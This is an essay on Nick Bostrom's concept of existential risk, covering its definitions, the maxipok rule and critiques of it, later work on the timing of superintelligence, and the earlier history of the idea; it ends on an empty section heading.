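# Existential risk: Nick Bostrom's concept, its influence, and whether civilisation can be made robust

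## What an existential risk is

An existential risk threatens to end humanity or to destroy permanently most of what humanity could become. If such a risk comes true, the event is called an existential catastrophe. Nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroid impacts and badly designed artificial superintelligence are among the usual candidates. People had feared the end of the world long before the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defined the category in 2002, and a research field has since grown up around it. Bostrom proposed grouping human extinction with certain outcomes that people would survive, and treating them all as different in kind from ordinary disasters, however large.

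### The definition of 2002

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity form a grid of six cells, and the paper gives an example for each.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
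| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The second half of that definition follows from the way Bostrom uses "terminal". A terminal outcome either annihilates its victims or cripples them so badly and irreversibly that they can no longer hope for the sort of life they aspire to. This includes permanent brain damage or a lifetime in prison for one person, and permanent enslavement for a people, as well as death and genocide. Humanity could likewise suffer a terminal outcome without going extinct. Bostrom calls a disaster "endurable" if the survivors can recover or find some way to cope, even though it may kill millions.

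Bostrom classes a Nazi-style regime that rules the world for ten years as endurable. It would be horrible, and might well be terminal for the groups it persecuted, but humanity could eventually recover. If the same regime had surveillance or mind-control technology good enough to defeat every revolt for ever, it would be an existential catastrophe because humanity could never recover, even if each year of its rule were no crueller than in the first case.

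Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes, two of them named after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a *crunch*, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's term for a society of beings enhanced by technology far beyond present human capacities. For instance, civilisation might collapse after using up the easily mined coal, oil and metals needed to rebuild it. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs. In a *shriek*, posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. This could happen if a single human mind, copied onto a computer, made itself superintelligent and prevented everyone else from doing the same. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually changes,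 perhaps through evolutionary competition, until the things people value have all but disappeared.

### The restatement of 2013

Eleven years later, Bostrom revised most of this definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk now threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The words "premature" and "desirable" are new. Bostrom added "premature" because the universe will eventually run down, so no civilisation can last for ever. If humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential before then, he does not consider its end a catastrophe and calls its history an existential success. The word "desirable" explicitly brings values into the definition.

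The 2013 grid is also larger. Scope now has five steps: personal, local, global, trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity, the new name for intensity, runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. The loss of one hair is in the bottom corner of the grid. Existential risks are in the top corner, at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. A short-lived world tyranny has changed position. It now counts as crushing, and is not an existential risk only because its scope in time is limited.

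Putting time and space on one axis makes some risks hard to classify. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, examined an intermediate grid that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published in 2008, and pointed out that its first three steps of scope measure how far a harm spreads among people, while the next measures how long it lasts. A survivable mutation that one person passes on to every descendant is both personal and transgenerational, and the grid has no cell for it. Ageing also fits badly, since it kills every individual but leaves the species alive; the 2008 grid had a question mark beside it. Torres would split scope into two measures, the number of people affected at one time and the number affected over time. The criticism applies equally to the 2013 version, which kept the mixed axis and lengthened it. Torres objects to how the grid sorts risks, but still counts both extinction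 and the worst kinds of permanent, survivable ruin as existential risks.

The four new classes of existential risk depend on the idea of technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. Bostrom supposes that such a civilisation could settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. It need not do any of these things, as long as it could do them quickly if it chose.

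- **Human extinction.** Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or collapses and recovers over and over again. Bostrom doubts that the last two patterns could hold indefinitely: the longer the period, the likelier it is that humanity breaks out upwards to maturity or downwards to ruin.
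- **Flawed realisation.** Humanity reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can feasibly put this right. Machines might replace people and build a rich, capable civilisation while having no conscious experience, so that nobody was there to enjoy it. Or a good beginning might be unsustainable and doomed to decay.
- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and loses them later, perhaps to hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom lists this class for completeness, since the present generation can do nothing about it beyond making sure that humanity reaches maturity in good order.

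The old classes correspond only roughly to the new ones. Evolutionary competition and hostile aliens were both classed as whimpers, but evolutionary competition now falls under flawed realisation and hostile aliens under subsequent ruination.

### Extinction, value and "humanity"

Humanity could suffer a great and permanent loss without going extinct. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, from which advanced civilisation never re-emerges. Even if people lived like that for a very long time, most of the lives and welfare that the future could have held would be lost.

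Not every theory of value treats extinction as a great loss. If reducing suffering has very strong priority over increasing happiness, an early and painless end to humanity might not be bad at all, since it would prevent all later human suffering. Greaves observes that someone with this view may still want a concept of existential catastrophe, because a permanent and miserable dictatorship would qualify on almost anyone's theory. Bostrom's slightly different approach is to count every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe by definition, whether or not it is bad all things considered, while allowing that some extinctions might be relatively benign.

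*Homo sapiens* could also disappear without extinction in this sense, because "humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life. "Intelligent" means roughly having the capacity for language, science, technology and cumulative culture. If people evolved, or altered themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with anyone now alive, the biological species would be gone, but nothing of value need be lost. Bostrom adds that permanently ruling out any such change might itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves includes sentience alongside intelligence in the definition, which matters if the successors are machines.

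According to Bostrom, two of the four classes, extinction and permanent stagnation, rest on purely descriptive criteria, but calling a mature civilisation "dismally flawed" or its prospects "ruined" requires some view of what a good future contains. He compares the concept to democracy. A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but some states can't be classified without taking sides on a moral or political question. Some flawed futures are just as easy to recognise, such as one where a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused.

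The 2013 wording seems to imply that the judgement reaches further than this division suggests. It is a question of fact whether technology has stopped short of maturity, but a value judgement whether stopping there destroys a *desirable* potential. A person who believes that a modest, peaceful civilisation lasting a billion years would contain most of what matters has no reason to call it a catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), reports a similar criticism, that Bostrom's pictures of a desirable future owe a great deal to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings by technology, and that most people now alive would be unlikely to share them. This is a strong objection to counting a comfortable plateau as a disaster, but a much weaker one to counting extinction or an unrecovered collapse, which people with very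 different ideals can agree in fearing.

### How permanent the loss must be

The word "potential" also makes it unclear how permanent a loss must be. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defined an existential catastrophe in 2020 as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves considers a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of falling. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, then humanity has lost no potential, which seems wrong.

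Greaves therefore prefers a definition by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is some large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%. In words, the event must cost a large part of what extinction would cost. Put the expected value of the future at 100 before the dictatorship and at 0 after extinction, and suppose that life under the dictators is worth no more than extinction. A 1% chance of getting back to 100 leaves an expected value of 1. The takeover has cost 99 of the 100 points and qualifies on either threshold.

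Greaves takes "given C" in the formula to mean "if C came about", not "if people learned of C". Suppose a dictatorship is secretly permanent, but its subjects still hope to overthrow it. When they learn the truth, their estimate of how good the future will be collapses, but the takeover had already done the damage. Greaves's reading therefore counts the takeover as the catastrophe and the discovery only as evidence of it.

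A definition based on expected value alone may also include too much. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in one century, all in torment, after which the world returns to normal. The total loss could equal that of extinction even though the future afterwards is intact. Adding a condition of permanence, as Bostrom's wording does, would exclude this case. The two approaches give much the same list of realistic cases, but the formula avoids having to define "permanent" as "without the slightest chance of recovery".

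### Risk as the people at the time see it

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of the people who built the bomb worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific leader, ordered a study, and Bostrom suggests that the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of the risk of human extinction. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created. He uses "risk" in a subjective sense, meaning the probability that a reasonable person should assign to a disaster on the evidence available at the time. An empty cave is dangerous in this sense if you cannot tell from outside whether a hungry lion lives in it.

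On this understanding, a calculation can reduce a risk even if nothing else in the world changes. But the calculation may be wrong, and the estimate should include that possibility. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds about one in a million to the estimate, a thousand times the figure in the analysis. These numbers are only an illustration, but Bostrom thinks that this kind of uncertainty often accounts for most of the estimated risk when the danger is improbable, enormous and poorly understood.

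Bostrom reasons similarly about values. If humanity is unsure whether some future would be good, choosing it is risky even if everyone knows exactly what would happen. For example, if a perfectly reliable genie offered to grant humanity any future it wished for, one existential risk would remain, because humanity could wish for the wrong thing.

### Global catastrophic risk

A second term, *global catastrophic risk*, covers disasters that do very great harm worldwide and from which recovery may be possible. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins find no single crisp definition in the literature. According to *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), the most common threshold is the death of at least 10% of the world's population within months to years, or about 800 million people today. By that definition, a nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it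 would be an existential one only if the survivors died out or never regained what they had lost.

In Bostrom's 2013 grid, existential risks are the most severe global catastrophic risks, and writers often describe them that way. If a global catastrophe is defined by a threshold of deaths, however, the two categories only overlap. A world government that froze progress for ever, or a gradual replacement of people by unconscious machines, would be an existential catastrophe but might never kill a tenth of humanity within a few years. The distinction matters in practice because Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, and a death toll alone cannot show whether an event is one.

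*The existential risk space of climate change* (2022) uses "existential risk" more loosely than Bostrom does, to include threats to the lives or basic needs of individuals, communities and states, as well as of humanity. A coastal village that has to move faces an existential risk under this definition but not under Bostrom's.

### Robustness and the three layers of defence

Robustness is civilisation's ability to come through many kinds of shocks, including unforeseen ones, without permanent loss. Jehn and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the ability to withstand the first shock and limit the immediate harm. They treat it as one part of resilience, together with recovery and adaptation.

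Defences against catastrophe come in three layers. Prevention stops a disaster from starting. Response keeps one that has started from becoming global. Resilience lets some people survive a global disaster and rebuild.

All three layers suit dangers that arrive as an event, such as a war, an outbreak or an impact. They are less suited to lock-in, where values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. Food stores and bunkers would do nothing to weaken an entrenched world tyranny, and might help it last longer if it owned them.

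## The argument that preventing existential catastrophe comes first

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone who wants to benefit humankind as a whole, ahead of such obviously good causes as curing diseases and ending poverty. This is a much stronger claim than the one almost everyone accepts, that the end of humanity would be bad and somebody should try to prevent it. His main argument is about how much the future could contain and starts from a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984.

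### Parfit's comparison

Parfit imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed that most people would pick the first, between peace and the 99% war, and psychologists have since tested that belief. The first difference is greater if only deaths in the war count. In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war kills about 7.9 billion, and killing the survivors adds only another 80 million deaths.

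Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the war that kills everyone also prevents all later generations from existing. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, civilisation so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

Parfit's comparison depends on the surviving 1% being able to recover, since a collapse without recovery would eliminate most of the same future that extinction would. We can therefore use his case to judge how much worse extinction would be than a recoverable disaster, but not to predict which kind of disaster a real nuclear war would be.

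Bostrom took up the comparison in 2013 and added that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show on a graph of world population. Someone who pictures an existential catastrophe as a somewhat larger version of these events will misjudge it because, unlike them, it would mean the loss of everything that would have come afterwards.

### Counting future lives

To turn this into a calculation, Bostrom simplifies the ethics. He assumes that a life usually has significant positive value and that two similar lives have twice the value of one. He also assumes that a life of a given length and quality is worth the same whenever it happens, and whether the person already exists or will exist only because of what people do now. He says these assumptions could be relaxed, but the calculation depends most on the last one. Someone who thinks morality concerns only people who already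 exist has no reason to add trillions of possible lives to the total.

Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the number of future lives leaves out space travel and artificial minds. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, that allows 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of roughly a century each. This is about a million times the present population.

Now suppose that some action reduces existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, say from 10% to 9.999999%. As a fraction, the reduction is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is therefore

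10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

or a hundred million. Hardly anybody would notice such a change in the risk, yet by this reckoning it is worth as much as saving a hundred million people.

The number grows enormously if humanity leaves the Earth. Bostrom puts the potential of biological humans spread through the accessible universe at 10³⁴ years of life or more. If future minds run mainly on computers, he arrives at a minimum of 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience, equal to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He then gives this last estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and considers a reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. His inputs give

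10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom states the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. He also mistakenly equates 10⁵⁴ years of experience with 10⁷¹ computer operations. He assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, so 10⁷¹ operations would amount to 10⁵⁴ *seconds* of experience, or about 3 × 10⁴⁶ years. If the figure for operations is correct, the expected gain falls to about 3 × 10²² lives, which is still more than he states. Neither mistake undermines the argument, because almost any number of this kind is far larger than whatever it is compared with.

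The enormous figures also make people suspicious of the argument. Bostrom observes that one might conclude from them that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than certainly saving a billion lives. He adds in a note that ethical theories which add up value in this way have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. A person can share those doubts and still think existential risk very important, because the case for working on it does not require chances as small as 10⁻²⁰. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 80 million lives in expectation even if only people alive today counted. The enormous figures matter for the further claim that this work comes before everything else.

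The multiplication also depends on humanity surviving for the full billion years if it is saved today. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, surviving this century secures much less of that future. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection at length.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom applied the same way of counting to the speed of progress. He argued that utilitarians should maximise safety, meaning the probability that the accessible universe is eventually settled, even though each year of delay loses an immense number of happy lives. Suppose the value of the future comes evenly over a billion years. A year's delay then loses a billionth of it, while one percentage point of existential risk loses a hundredth of its expected value, as much as ten million years of delay.

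### Maxipok and its limits

These considerations led Bostrom to maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which is one without existential catastrophe. When he proposed it in 2002, he called it "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning a rule that aims for an outcome above some threshold and treats all outcomes above it as equally good.

From the start, Bostrom presented the rule as at best a rule of thumb, because there are other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. It applies only when people act out of impersonal concern for humankind, not when a parent is deciding how to spend the evening. It is meant to help people with limited money and goodwill set priorities. Bostrom thought they were especially likely to misjudge the priority of existential risks, since a risk that has not yet come true causes no visible suffering, and working against it brings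 little of the satisfaction of helping someone in person.

Maxipok is easily confused with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad, but the two lead to very different behaviour. No action can remove existential risk altogether. For example, Bostrom notes that a collapse of the vacuum of space could have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and might reach the Earth at any moment. Since extinction is a possible result of every action, a follower of maximin should pick the action that turns out best if the end is near. Under maximin, in Bostrom's words, we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". A follower of maxipok considers how probable the bad outcome is, and so has a reason to make it less probable.

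### Reasons that do not depend on adding up lives

Many people reject the arithmetic because they do not think of possible people as a quantity to be increased. Bostrom offers them other reasons to prioritise preventing existential catastrophe. The most developed comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, who proposed in 1989 that ethics in this area should rest on a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, which people broadly share. The project includes the search for knowledge and for a more just society, the arts, particular cultural traditions, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren. Adams thought we owe this project some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end it or drastically reduce its scope.

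Adams also cares about continuity. He compares human history to a person's life, whose shape matters as well as the quality of each experience in it. Someone loyal to the human project might therefore see it as a defeat if equally happy strangers took humanity's place, even though someone who adds up welfare should be content.

Bostrom also mentions duties to the past. People now alive have inherited a civilisation that others spent thousands of years building, and may have a duty as its custodians to pass it on. He adds that extinction would frustrate strong preferences that most living people hold, and thinks it plausible that a majority, after informed deliberation, would favour policies to prevent it. Another argument, from analogy, is that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everybody is presumably wrong too.

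Bostrom's last reason is that humanity may be badly confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able to imagine the best things it could do. It should therefore preserve its ability to find out and to change course. He says it should aim for a state with much greater knowledge and judgement, a better ability to coordinate, more technology and resources, and values that have not become corrupted on the way. An existential catastrophe would make that impossible. This reason should appeal even to critics who find his own picture of a good future unrepresentative, since it lets later people decide what future to pursue.

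Bostrom thinks that humanity needs a sustainable trajectory more than a sustainable state, so he does not conclude that standing still is the safest course. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket could stay on its launch pad for a long time, or coast through space for much longer, but in mid-air it will crash when its fuel runs out. Burning less fuel so as to hover would only postpone the crash. He admits that the safest path for humanity, unlike the best rate of burning fuel, is a problem without a known solution.

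These reasons give people with quite different moral views strong grounds for caring about existential risk, but much weaker grounds for putting it first. A duty to one's ancestors does not become 10³⁶ times stronger when an estimate of future lives rises from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵². It has to be weighed against other duties, including those to people now dying of preventable diseases. Bostrom accepts that moral theories may differ substantially about how much priority existential risk should have, and cites James Lenman, who argues that it hardly matters when humanity goes extinct as long as it is not too soon. Bostrom even allows that an existential catastrophe could be a good thing if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

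### Better and worse futures

Even if someone accepts the whole argument from value, it does not follow that they should adopt maxipok. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agreed that what matters most is how our actions affect the far future. But preventing a catastrophe is only one way to affect it. People might also make small, lasting improvements to what Beckstead calls the world's development trajectory, as the framers of the United States constitution shaped later politics. He objected that Bostrom had shown the future to be enormously valuable without showing that reducing existential risk is the most effective way to increase that value. An hour spent on a smaller problem may achieve more than an hour spent on a bigger one.

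MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, give this objection a precise form. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which one simply wastes the time or money available. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Px and Kx are these quantities if one takes the action, and Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. Measuring value from the level of a catastrophe, which therefore counts as zero, the action's total impact is

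PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The term (Px − Pb)Kb is the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The term Px(Kx − Kb) is its *trajectory impact*, the gain from making a surviving civilisation better. Someone following maxipok considers only the existential impact.

To show how that could go wrong, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and strengthen authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a future without the government has a value of 1, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and accepting it has an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Accepting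 it has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. Maxipok favours accepting the government, even though refusing it has the higher expected value.

The oddity is clearer if we change the example slightly, so that the government would probably do no lasting damage but would have a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny no better than extinction.

| Choice | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Expected value |
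|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Government that certainly costs 5% of future value | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Government with a 5% chance of permanent tyranny | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |

The two governments have the same expected value, but under maxipok one should welcome the first and oppose the second, because only the second's loss takes the form of an existential risk.

Still, the figures favour the objection because they weigh a permanent loss against the risk of a single century. If the terrorists remained a threat and the 1% risk recurred every century, the chance of surviving would fall below 95% within six centuries, and the government would begin to look like the better option. A follower of maxipok would also consider risks from sources other than the terrorists, including any from the government. Bostrom warned in 2013 that a global authority strong enough to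 monitor everyone could create very significant existential risks of its own.

### Whether the future is all or nothing

The example works because one possible future in it is worth 95% as much as another. If realistic futures were all either superb or nearly worthless, the trajectory impact of any action would be negligible and maxipok would be sound. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption *Dichotomy*. More exactly, Dichotomy is the claim that the difference life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe is almost certain to fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing anyone does can move it to a value in between. They consider three arguments for it.

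One reason to put preventing existential catastrophe first is that every reasonably good civilisation might eventually become an excellent one. Once a society passed some ethical threshold, it might drift towards the best possible arrangement. MacAskill and Assadi counter with the example of an immortal dictator who controls everything. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

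A more ingenious version of the argument holds that people soon have enough for themselves, so the extremely rich people of the future will spend nearly all their additional resources on doing good, even if they care about it only a little. But some selfish wants, such as the wish to live as long as possible, have no natural limit. People may also spend their fortunes on the wrong moral causes, such as filling the galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

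Another argument is that there might be a low limit to how good a future can be. Few of us would trade a guaranteed future of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people living freely on an unspoiled Earth for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If that guaranteed future is already close to the best possible, most futures in which humanity survives might be too.

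However, the ceiling would have to be conveniently placed, low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it and high enough for the present world to be far below it. A limit on goodness also doesn't limit badness. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi count roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so with a low ceiling on goodness and no limit on badness, the worst feasible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a minute chance of it would then give humanity's survival a negative expected value, and anyone who reasoned this way might have to promote extinction. A defender could also add a limit on badness, but would then have to say that the larger hell is hardly worse than the smaller one.

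The remaining argument, which runs in the opposite direction, is that the best use of matter and energy may be so much better than ordinary uses that only a civilisation devoted to it achieves anything comparable. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium". Human experience gives the idea some support. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the runner-up. But people's sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic, but they warn that even if almost all *possible* uses of resources are worthless, it doesn't follow that almost all *likely* uses are. For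 example, almost none of the possible arrangements of matter are working cars, but General Motors still makes them.

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. If those who make valorium hold a third of the resources, the future has about a third of its possible value, which falls in neither of the two clusters. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it relies on no theory of pleasure or moral progress, only on the observation that people with different values divide things up.

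Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who gives some credence to an all-or-nothing future and some to a continuous range of outcomes should average the two, which puts substantial probability on outcomes in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too simple, because the theories that imply Dichotomy would dominate the average if they also assigned far more value to the best futures. But that would require a way to compare value across moral theories, and philosophers have not agreed on one. And if the theory with the highest stakes dominates, a theory with even higher stakes can always displace it.

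A separate defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything short of catastrophe fade in time. Empires fall and values change, so perhaps only extinction has permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this would justify maximising the chance of *survival*, which is a narrower aim than maxipok, because on this view no dictatorship would be permanent either. They also think the view is false. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways it could happen. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. And if a star system is easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it first may keep it permanently.

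### What can be said for maxipok

Bostrom answered Beckstead in an e-mail that Beckstead published with the essay. Bostrom wrote that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until one arrives at "do what is best" and has "achieved perfect sterility". He pointed out that permanent confinement to a radically inferior state is already an existential catastrophe, so maxipok covers the largest changes of trajectory. He thought extinction "quite dichotomous", and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. But he conceded that the concept is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value, and that global values and coordination might affect the long-term outcome by degrees. In 2013, then, the two agreed about when the rule fails but differed over how often those conditions hold.

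A rule of thumb can also be worth keeping despite a counterexample. The research organisation Forethought published *Against Maxipok* (2026), a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy objected that a heuristic cannot be true or false. "Strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt the rule as a guide, can be false. The world-government case shows that the rule sometimes gives the wrong answer, which Bostrom never denied. To show that people should drop it, a critic would need to offer a rule that would serve them better and that they could actually apply.

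This is the strongest ground for maxipok, because no real government would have a figure like the 5% in the example. People with very different ideals can agree that extinction is worth preventing, and can often say what would make it less likely. They will disagree about whether a given constitution would make the next billion years better, and even those who agree will struggle to predict its effects. Beckstead observed that nobody could have foreseen Jesus's lasting influence. He took this as a reason to favour broad improvements, such as those in education, science and political systems, over detailed plans. Many of those improvements would also reduce existential risk, and Bostrom's e-mail made clear that maxipok permits indirect methods.

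In practice, the two approaches often lead to the same work. They differ when a measure against catastrophe would itself fix something in place, such as who governs or who owns the resources of space. The permanent harm from this is hard to estimate, but leaving it out amounts to estimating it at zero. MacAskill and Assadi would postpone some irreversible decisions, for example by putting reauthorisation clauses into major treaties or temporarily banning claims to territory in space, and would try to keep power distributed when decisions cannot wait. They do not estimate how much any of these measures would achieve. Their argument is strong enough to reject maxipok as the *sole* aim of people who care about the long term, but it does not show that such people have a better use for their next pound than reducing existential risk. They do not deny that existential risk matters, and their argument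 relies on the same vast future as Bostrom's.

### Bostrom's later position

Bostrom (2026) takes a very different approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when it would be best to develop AI far more capable than people, considering only the interests of those now alive. He calls this a person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also includes all the people who might ever exist. He says existential risk is central to the impersonal perspective, while the risk of individual death stands out in the person-affecting one.

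The change of perspective transforms the answer. In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability *x*, or give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which works out at about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, instead of never, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

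that is, if *x* is below about 97%. A person who counted future generations would be appalled by a gamble like that when the alternative was to wait and make the technology safer. Even from the person-affecting side, Bostrom's fuller models often favour some delay once waiting reduces the danger.

In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he would "all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it could be one component of a more complex view, like a caucus in a parliament of moral theories. In a *Wired* interview quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* (2026), the interviewer objected that extinction also means no more births. Bostrom replied that he had "obviously been very concerned with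 that", but that the new paper was about a different question. In these remarks he neither withdraws nor reaffirms maxipok, which he had always addressed to people acting from impersonal concern. He had planned to analyse the timing of superintelligence from the impersonal side as well, with the aim of minimising existential risk, but left that for future work which, he warned, "might never get done".

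## How the concept spread and shaped a field

Bostrom's 2002 paper gave people who worried about quite different dangers a common name for what they feared: "existential risk". Others had already recognised that humanity could die out, and had argued that this would mean the loss of future lives as well as present ones. A small academic field has since formed around the term, with research centres, wealthy donors and some influence on governments. Bostrom contributed to this growth, though some of it would probably have happened without him.

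### Before 2002

Stories about the end of the world may be as old as writing, but the idea that our species could die out is fairly recent. A religious apocalypse has a purpose, and in most versions conscious life goes on somewhere else. According to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a summary of an interview with the historian of ideas, extinction was hard to imagine because, for most of Western history, thinkers believed that the total amount of value in the universe could not change. Many also thought that other worlds had inhabitants, and Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets did. These beliefs weakened as naturalists accepted that strange fossils were the remains of extinct species, and Darwin later placed human beings among the animals.

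Novelists took up the idea of human extinction early. In 1805 Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published a novel about the last man, and in 1826 Mary Shelley published another, in which a plague helps to kill everyone but the narrator. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces the idea of extinction by self-improving machines to an essay that Samuel Butler wrote in 1863.

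Nuclear weapons made extinction a political subject. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by people who had worked on the bomb, printed a clock on its cover set to seven minutes to midnight. Its editor moved the hands to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet test, and the Doomsday Clock has been a gauge of danger ever since. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued a manifesto warning that "a war with H-bombs might possibly put an end to the human race". It led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War stayed in contact and, according to Beard and Bronson, prepared the ground for treaties on nuclear testing, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

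These campaigners mostly dealt with one danger at a time. Isaac Asimov surveyed the whole range in a 1979 book, and the philosopher John Leslie did the same in *The End of the World* (1996). Leslie also defended the "doomsday argument", in which we reason as if each of us were a random sample from all the humans who will ever live. Roughly 60 to 100 billion people have been born so far. If the final total is 200 billion, we are near the middle, which is unremarkable, but if it is 100 trillion, we are among the very first, which would be a strange coincidence. Leslie concluded that people underestimate the chance of early extinction. Most people outside the field remain sceptical of the argument.

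The argument about lost generations also predates Bostrom. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that ending the human race would be the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view, though he was thinking of a universal refusal to have children. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years.

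### From a talk to a field

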